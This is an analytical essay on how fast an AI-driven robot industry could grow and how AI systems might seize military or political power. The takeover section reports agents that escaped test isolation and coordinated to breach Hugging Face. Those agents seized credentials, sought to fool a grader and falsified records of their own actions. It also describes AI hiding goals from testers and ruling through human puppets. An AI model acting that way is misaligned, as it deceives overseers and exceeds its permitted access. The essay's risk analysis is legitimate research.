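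Other sceptics dispute theories in which growth accelerates because a richer economy produces more new ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes this objection but still expects an intelligence explosion and faster technological progress. The objection hardly affects Binder's basic calculation, which includes no research, but it does apply to the move from yearly to weekly doublings, which needs a long series of improvements.

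Adoption takes time too. Binder says that delays of a few years are "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a long-run forecast, but it is a poor answer to critics of catastrophe scenarios, who are arguing about whether a robot economy could appear within a year or two of superintelligence. He also points to how quickly people took up chatbots, but they did so on phones and computers they already owned. The slow rebuilding of factories around the electric motor is a closer comparison. Building new robot factories avoids some of that delay because nobody has to reorganise old ones, but construction also takes time. In Binder's own model of the change from today's economy, growth takes several years to reach its maximum rate.

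Governments might also forbid an industrial explosion. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks that stopping it would be very hard, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than those that didn't, and "someone would say yes". The incentive is real, but his calculation is for a closed economy that already has all 398 industries. A small country that allowed the robots would have few of those industries and would depend on others for chips, machine tools and much else. If the countries that make those things refused to sell them, it would have to build most of an industrial economy before that economy could start doubling. The United States and China are in a better position to go ahead alone, so Binder's argument is most convincing if at least one of them wants to.

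## How long it would take to get there from today's factories

A fully automated industry might double in about a year, but none exists today. The current economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services, few machine tools, and only tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, most of which do little useful work. The date of any industrial explosion depends on how quickly this economy could become one that runs without people.

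### The first million robots

If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, customers would want billions of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long factories would take to meet that demand. They put output in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

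The trend has held so far in 2026, although the counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a fourth from the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total. The research firm that counted more than 22,000 also found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, or doubled about every six months.

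Denain and Rivière also looked at what happened to the output of complicated goods when demand suddenly jumped, mostly because of wars.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
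| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. That range leaves out drone production, which sped up least, and synthetic rubber production, which sped up most but still took four years to become an industry. Suppose demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at these rates would bring output to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

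The physical requirements suggest somewhat less time. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually ten to twelve. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers are small relative to the world economy, so the main constraint on building the factories is construction time.

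Gears are a tighter limit. A motor spins fast but weakly, so each major joint needs a precise set of gears, called a reducer, to turn speed into force. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six. It makes about 2 million of another type, and each humanoid needs four. Either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers get the entire supply. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. The present supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of motors for about 4.5 million, though Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low because public data are scarce.

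None of these parts is especially hard to make. Reducers need micrometre precision, compared with nanometres for chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand. Overall, they judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

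The estimate assumes that ordinary people manage the whole expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. Both choices make the estimated expansion slower than it would be in a catastrophe scenario. Robot labour would probably matter little in the first two years because there would be too few robots. Superintelligent management could matter from the first day, but nobody has measured how much.

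### The rest of the economy

Robots are a small part of what a self-sufficient industry needs. Binder modelled the wider change in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*. He starts with a simple case in which investors divert part of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If Y is the output of the existing economy, s the share that investors divert and g the automated sector's own growth rate, its capital after t years is

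K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The share s multiplies the result, while time appears in the exponent, so starting with a small share delays growth relatively little. If investors divert 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, a 130-fold cut, it doubles in about twelve years, a delay of about seven.

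Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries and computes the fastest path from today's mix of output to the mix that grows fastest, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. The path starts on the day machines can do every job.

Machinery and metals double within months, because today's economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity grows the slowest of the essential industries, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Every industry uses energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

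| Energy output compared with today | Machines used as now | Machines used around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new equipment starts working as soon as someone pays for it. With an average construction delay of half a year and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with machines running around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first takes nearly seven years. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because most are in use and much of the rest is housing.

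Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive before they become abundant, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. He also thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

The model's estimate could be too short or too long. Its planner always chooses the best investment and never waits to see whether the technology works. Real investors would hesitate and early robot crews would make mistakes, which would lengthen the transition. But the economy would probably have shifted towards automation before the last human job disappeared, which would shorten it. The model also covers only the United States, which makes few humanoid robots.

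### Thirteen doublings

A simple way to compare these estimates is to calculate how long the robot population would take to grow from 100,000 to a billion, or roughly one robot for every eight people. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings, so the answer depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | 1 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
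| 1.2 years | 4 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 1.1 years |

A steady doubling time is unrealistic, because the early doublings are easier. While robots are few, the human economy can supply them with metal, chips and electricity with little strain. Once there are hundreds of millions, their industry has to build its own mines and power stations. In Binder's transition model, with machines running around the clock and no construction delays, the number of robots starts at 100,000 and passes 20 million around the fourth year, doubling about every six months. After that, doublings take about a year, so a billion robots would arrive a little less than ten years after full automation. A one-month doubling time would first need the large improvements in technology discussed in the previous section.

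*AI 2027* is much faster at the beginning. A year after its first superintelligence, the special economic zones are making robots at a rate of 12 million a year, whereas Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a jump in demand. If all the scenario's robots were humanoids, the supply of reducers would have to grow 24-fold in about the time it takes to build one round of factories. But its robots come in many shapes, and the world already makes far more arms, drones and wheeled machines than humanoids, so the true gap is smaller.

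The scenario assumes that superintelligent managers convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. That assumption alone is enough to take production from 200,000 robots a year to 12 million, a 60-fold increase. American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, and five years of such growth compressed into one would multiply output about 170 times. The scenario presents the factor of five as a reasonable but very uncertain guess, and gives sensible reasons for it. The zones can buy whatever they need from the human economy, high pay brings in workers, and the AI guides each worker through a phone or glasses. But all of this speeds up decisions and labour, and some of the delay comes from installing and testing precise equipment.

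*AI 2027* also supports its later growth rate with a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory, which probably weighs less than a million tons and produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A robot industry might therefore reproduce its own weight in under a year. The calculation leaves out the steelworks, battery plants and mines that supply the factory. Binder's tables are better evidence because they include all of these, but his answer is similar, at roughly a year.

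The later part of the build-out is harder to defend. According to *AI 2027*'s notes, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, to a doubling every seven or eight months. That allows about two doublings between the end of 2028 and early 2030, when robots and factories have filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean". All the world's towns, roads and factories now cover about a million square kilometres, and a tenth of the ocean is about 36 million. Even an industry already as large as the whole human economy at the end of 2028 would need about five doublings to cover that much water at the same density. At the scenario's growth rate, the crowding that leads to the killing in 2030 would come a couple of years later.

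### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI systems could survive without people, which cannot be determined by counting robots. They discuss this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep expanding after a plague killed everyone. She thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive, although it might take power earlier, while people still worked for it.

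Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's general reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than anyone expects. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects repairs, supervision and thin profits slowed their spread. Cotra could fairly answer that a robot able to replace any worker would be far more profitable than one that delivers lunch.

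Lee and Cotra disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Lee points to their bodies. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and no robot hand comes close. Cotra thinks poor control is the bigger problem, as it was with self-driving cars. Denain and Rivière offer some support for Cotra's view, noting that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines for them, perhaps by adding bigger knobs.

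Repair may be a more serious obstacle than hands. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week costs more than it is worth. The robot population can grow only if robots last long enough to pay for their own replacements. Suppose a robot does enough work to pay for its replacement in five months. If it lasts two years, it can produce nearly five robots, but if it lasts only four months, the population shrinks, however good its hands are. The requirement for real machines is less strict, because replacing one motor is much cheaper than replacing a whole robot. Still, evidence about how long humanoids last in daily work would be more useful for estimating the date of self-sufficiency than another count of shipments.

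Lee expects most automation to use specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. These people would be hard to replace because the work is so spread out. If the industry needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machine jams. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, possibly tens of millions. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track how the number falls.

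Chip factories depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on exactly this work, since chip supply limits the whole AI industry and automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that a very capable AI could learn as the specialists did, by reading and practicing, badly at first.

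The transfer would be easier than in Lee's thought experiment, because the specialists won't vanish before AI has had years to work beside them. The thought experiment is more persuasive about the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI on these suppliers' work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle that work, as general language models came to handle many kinds of writing at once. She would push her dates back if these robots stopped improving over the next few years.

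Lee and Binder are closer on manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If production starts from 100,000 robots, reaching a billion in that time requires a doubling every nine to eighteen months, which is close to Binder's range. Most of Lee's fifty years passes before there is a good prototype. How long that takes depends on how fast AI improves, so a software intelligence explosion would shorten his forecast too.

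### Wrong parts and slow boats

George Hotz, whose company comma makes driver-assistance devices, thinks people who have never manufactured anything underestimate these difficulties. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he attacks a scenario with data centers in the ocean. He says that suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails at random after twenty minutes, a chip warps in the oven, and barnacles grow on everything. Shipping from China takes three weeks no matter how intelligent the cargo's owner is, and making a chip takes three months even though people are barely involved. Hotz grants that all of this is manageable, but he argues that human slowness rarely causes the delay, so faster thinking would not remove it. Kaveh makes a similar complaint about supply chains.

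The numbers already include much of this friction. Wartime factories also received the wrong parts, and fighter output still nearly tripled every year. Binder's tables record what industries bought, including freight and material they later scrapped. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, he also gives each industry its own construction delay and adds time for starting up chip factories.

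A long production time also doesn't mean a low rate of production. A chip factory can start new chips every day, so after the first three months it also finishes chips every day. In the one-product economy described earlier, which doubles every 13 months, adding a three-month delay to every investment lengthens the doubling time to about 15 months. At that speed, the time Hotz's boat spends at sea hardly matters. It would matter a great deal to an industry that doubled every week, which would grow eightfold during the voyage and about 8,000-fold while a chip was being made. His objection is therefore decisive against weekly doublings in an industry that relies on today's chips and shipping, but it is weak against yearly doublings.

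Hotz is more persuasive about new products, because records of past production describe goods that engineers had already made to work. The factories in *AI 2027* use designs "generations ahead" of existing ones, so someone would have to find out why, for example, a new component fails after twenty minutes. An AI could test a thousand copies at once and diagnose the fault much faster than a person. It couldn't run a five-year wear test in a month, although engineers do speed up such tests with heat and heavy loads. Binder's delays also leave out order queues, such as the years that customers now wait for large transformers. That is right for an economy already growing at its maximum rate, but anyone starting from today's factories would have to join the queue, outbid others or build a transformer plant first.

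### Skipping the factories

According to Hotz, sudden takeovers in fiction depend on the AI having some trick for manipulating matter, and no such trick exists. Tiny self-copying machines are the closest real proposal. Cotra regards them as a separate route to self-sufficiency, in which an AI in a data center directs laboratory research until it produces something partly biological that can multiply. She finds it hard to be confident that the probability of this is very low, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI could invent such a thing.

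Smaller machines can work faster. If a machine is a fifth of the size and its tools move at the same speed, each motion takes a fifth of the time. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* calculated that a self-copying machine shop that doubled in about a year at full size could double in about five weeks if it were five times smaller and had several other improvements. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and parts a fifth of the size have to be made more precisely. Still, the speed advantage is why Forethought expects machines to get smaller as an industrial explosion continues.

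The engineer Eric Drexler took the idea to its limit in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers" that would build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom near it. An assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space around the reaction and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

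Drexler replied that an assembler's tool would carry a reactive molecule, not a single atom, to the right place on a surface, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. He gave the example of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, which achieve great precision without fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but objected that enzymes as chemists know them work in water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or computer chips. He asked Drexler to name any other chemistry he had in mind that offered the same control. Drexler answered that his machines would use mechanical positioning in a dry environment. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended.

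Smalley's original argument was too strong, because it would have ruled out living things. His later one was better, because he asked for a particular chemistry that could make the products Drexler promised. Drexler had published detailed calculations in the book *Nanosystems* in 1992, but calculations could not settle whether the reactions would work reliably. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast, or with how many errors, and it recommended experiments. Physicists have been able to position single atoms since 1989, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

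Bacteria prove part of what Drexler claimed, because they are molecular machines that copy themselves from stored instructions, in as little as twenty minutes. Doubling time can mislead, though. A single bacterium that kept doubling every twenty minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but real bacteria stop because they run out of food. In the *AI 2027* scenario, algae double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Real ocean algae can double about once a day, yet they don't cover the sea, partly because nitrogen, phosphorus and iron are scarce at the surface. A better design could use less of these nutrients but would still need raw materials.

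Like duckweed, bacteria multiply fast but cannot supply an industry. People have engineered bacteria to make insulin and other useful chemicals, but no organism makes advanced chips or power lines. A biological route to self-sufficiency would need either living machines that can build these things or computers that grow.

### How many experiments?

How long this would take depends heavily on how much an AI could work out without experiments. *Contra EY*, a forum reply to Yudkowsky, asks whether an AI could carry out such plans without trial and error. If it takes a week to grow and test a batch of engineered cells, a laboratory can run about fifty rounds a year, however fast the AI thinks in between. The AI could try thousands of designs in each round, which helps if it knows what to vary but helps less if each failure reveals a problem that nobody knew to look for.

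Simulation can replace some experiments. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins, which once took months of laboratory work to determine, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured. No such collection exists for the reactions Drexler proposed. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers would first need much more equipment for experiments. If nanotechnology is one of them, it would arrive after the robot factories, too late to remove the need for them.

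Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI could become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. Its example is Cotra's claim that molecular nanotechnology would probably arrive within a year or two of superhuman AI starting to drive research. Epoch AI finds the rapid improvement in AI plausible but has seen little work on how difficult molecular nanotechnology would be to invent.

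Epoch AI proposes engineering studies that define a technology exactly, specify the number of AI workers and their equipment, and estimate how long the work would take. If a billion AI systems with the skills of human experts could do the work in a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too, so nobody would have to predict how a superintelligence thinks. Such studies have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also shows a limit of the method, because it was right about what was possible but gave no date.

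Epoch AI knows of only one public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks, compared with a year and a half or more for an economy running on solar panels and batteries at ordinary costs. His result also bears on an objection from a reader of Forethought's note, who thought growth would be limited by the time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Another reader replied with the example of duckweed. Binder's design is stronger evidence than duckweed because engineers can check each part of it, but it assumes that the robots are available.

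## Taking power without building an industry first

Robots and factories would take years to multiply, but the world already has plenty of power stations, weapons and people who work for pay. AI systems that controlled enough of these could have decisive power long before they built anything of their own. Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, examines how this might happen in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). AI systems could take over armed forces' existing weapons, get new ones built, persuade or frighten armed forces into not fighting, or combine these routes. Steckler grants for the sake of argument that an AI might want power, but argues that it would be very unlikely to get it.

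### Weapons that need people

The US military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is guarded, needs a human crew and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

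Drones are a harder target than they seem, because most of today's "AI-enabled" ones still have human pilots, and the AI on board is a narrow program, unlike the general-purpose models in takeover scenarios. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it can fly, and a crew has to load the larger attack drones onto a catapult. An AI that hacked a warehouse full of drones would still need people to carry them outside and prepare them for launch.

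For this route to work, armed forces would first have to replace much of their equipment with machines that an AI could operate from start to finish. Steckler expects this to be slow, because the US military has trouble replacing old technology even when something better is for sale. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. Its nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it in the 2020s.

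These examples mostly show how armed forces behave when they are under no pressure to hurry. The American cavalry gave up its last horses during the Second World War, and Ukraine rebuilt much of its army around small drones within about three years of the Russian invasion in 2022. But people still fly most of those drones, so an army can adopt new machines quickly without handing control of them to AI.

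A bigger gap in Steckler's evidence is that it concerns equipment more than the orders given to the people who operate it. The pilot of a helicopter with no internet connection still follows a plan, and the plan depends on intelligence reports that somebody may have asked an AI to write. That AI couldn't steal the helicopter, but it might influence where the pilot flew it.

### Handing over the work

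The scenario Steckler criticises relies on this kind of influence. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's version and says Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman have told other versions. In these stories, companies, governments and armies give AI more and more of their work because it does the work well, until the AI systems they depend on can seize power.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why people might do this even if they saw the danger. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, software developers already need AI to find and fix security holes, because AI can now discover so many of them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI commits, and police may need drones to stop murders by drone. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. A country that refused on principle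 would then be defenceless unless its rivals refused too.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes a similar pressure in an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He says militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but competition may push them into it. The result could be a "battlefield singularity", in which war becomes too fast and complex for people to keep up. He expects AI to take on more of the "cognitive dimensions" of war. This change could happen much faster than the ones in Steckler's examples, because replacing a fleet of aircraft takes decades, while a staff officer can start using a language model on the day the security office approves it.

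AI may also not be very good at running wars. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in a national security journal, argues that commercial AI succeeds because of favourable institutional conditions that war may not offer, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have tended to frustrate ambitious military automation. This argument is strongest for battlefield command and weaker for supplies, maintenance schedules and computer security, which resemble commercial work. But an AI that ran only those could cripple an army, not make it attack.

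The AI would also have to conceal its aims from the people who tested it. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought discusses a related problem in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people who use AI to seize power. It expects careful testing before any military use, but warns that testers could find a secret loyalty very hard to detect, especially if the AI developer is technically far ahead of its overseers. That gap would be widest after a software intelligence explosion. Cotra points out that a lead of a few months means little today, but could become an enormous difference in capability if AI were speeding up research many times over. Governments might then have no defense against the leading company's AI except that AI itself.

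A government can also step in before this happens. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes in which an AI company's leader acts alone account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. One of the two most likely routes is an alliance between an elected leader and a top AI company.

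These estimates are mostly guesswork and assume obedient AI, but a misaligned system would face the same government. It would have one advantage over an ambitious executive, because officials would be using it and might not think of it as a rival. A reader of Cotra's essay thought governments were more likely to nationalise the AI companies, wholly or partly. Nationalisation would tighten security around the systems, but it would also give them easier access to weapons.

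Cotra gives a believable motive for handing work over to AI, but doesn't say when this would happen. Steckler's best reply is that if armed forces change over decades, AI will cause many smaller accidents first, and people will learn from them. One such accident happened in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and had reported it to the police, although it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused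 by one of its models* (2026) adds that the day before this announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, which did most of it. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. The agents also broke into OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test run, another internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to create an administrator credential for itself.

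METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then investigated what the agents had been trying to do. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. The agents already knew how to get the answers to their test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the program that marked it. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

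Cotra compares this with the typical publicly known cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent edited the tests it was supposed to pass or opened answer files it wasn't supposed to see. Measured from there, she feels the agents had already come more than 50% of the way to a complete AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gradually gain control of the company's research as people handed more of it over. By then governments and armies might depend on the company's models. The six-month forecast covers only setting up the hidden operation, though some readers took it as a forecast of takeover.

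Cotra's 50% refers to the agents' behavior, specifically how many of them cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how much they deceived people. Their physical power was no greater than before. They broke into computers, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they controlled, or tried to control, any other kind of machine. Administrator access can give an agent a whole network at once, but using a helicopter also requires a pilot and fuel.

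The incident is therefore strong evidence about the start of Cotra's story, because it shows that agents can get a long way inside a leading AI company even when there are warning signs weeks in advance. It is almost no evidence about the end. It also supports Steckler's argument, because the victim caught the attack within days and outsiders were investigating it within weeks. Cotra doubts that the next case will be so easy to see. These agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried.

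### Getting new weapons built

An AI that can't take an army's weapons might try to make its own. Steckler lists three ways to do this: build automated factories, take over existing ones, or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing. Building automated factories depends on the robot build-out described in the previous sections, which would take years. Few such factories already exist, and even those need people to deliver materials and repair the machines. Using human workers avoids most of the delay, as American fighter production in the Second World War showed.

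But thousands of workers and suppliers would then know about the weapons. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on LessWrong, presents a hypothetical AI that has secretly taken over one country and is building robots there. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack during this period, so according to the essay the work has to be quick and, at first, hidden. These requirements conflict because faster construction needs more steel, power and traffic, all of which satellites can see.

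An AI wouldn't need to hide the factories if a government wanted them. It could design weapons for a country afraid of its neighbours, and the country would pay for them, build them and perhaps let the AI run them. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. The AI would still be taking over a military's arsenal, but the weapons would be new and designed to work without crews. Steckler's points about helicopters and floppy disks would therefore no longer apply, though his doubts about whether the military would give up control would remain.

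Cotra also raises the possibility that a company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. How plausible this is depends on the speed of takeoff and on how much industry the weapons require. A fleet of warplanes requires a great deal, and engineered diseases require much less. But diseases would be useful in a takeover mainly as a threat, because they can't be used to guard data centers or arrest people.

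### Making armies stand down

In Steckler's remaining route, political or military leaders order their forces not to fight, and the forces obey. An AI might bribe, blackmail or persuade the leaders, or threaten them by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dares to resist, such as the American nuclear arsenal.

China and the United States agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that even if laws change, the use of these weapons will always depend on human decisions about politics and war. If so, human control offers some protection against an AI that launches missiles by itself, but less protection against one that misinforms the person who decides.

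In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Scharre asks whether an AI in Petrov's place would have shown the same judgement. An AI system trying to start a war could also have shown Petrov hundreds of missiles, and by the same reasoning he would have judged the attack real.

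People might also doubt an AI's threat to start a nuclear war, because the war would probably destroy the power stations and chip factories that the AI needs. The threat would be more credible if the AI was about to be shut down anyway and had nothing to lose. Even then, leaders would give in only if they expected surrender to leave them safer than resistance, and they would have little reason to trust promises from an AI that had just threatened to kill millions of people.

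The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that countries give in long before most of their people are dead. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The general point is right, but the German army was already deep inside the country and winning by then, and it stayed for five years to enforce the surrender. An AI that could kill as many people but had no soldiers would find it much harder to make anyone obey afterwards.

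Taking power would be easier if nobody knew they were surrendering. The LessWrong essay describes an AI that rules through human puppets, because people would resist an open takeover. Soldiers who would never obey an AI might well obey a president who always follows its advice. This would work better in a dictatorship with one all-powerful ruler than in a democracy, where the AI would have to influence a legislature, courts and new leaders every few years. The AI would also lose its power if its puppets stopped following its advice.

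Steckler accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome. He thinks takeover is improbable because so many things would have to go right, in sequence, while people were becoming more alert to the danger. But the obstacles aren't independent. If officials came to rely on AI for most of their information and planning, that alone would make it easier to misuse existing weapons, get new ones approved and mislead the people who give orders. Steckler's evidence describes armed forces that haven't made this change, and he wants advocates to concentrate on the dangers of poorly controlled AI in military settings. Cotra should be able to agree with that, since on her account, too, human crews and offline equipment are worth keeping.

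### RAND's attempt to kill everyone on paper

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a think tank, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if some people survived.

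Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They considered disease a plausible threat, but an AI would need some way to reach communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

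RAND's team found two possible routes to extinction, both immensely difficult. An attempt would fail unless the AI adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, but opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits.

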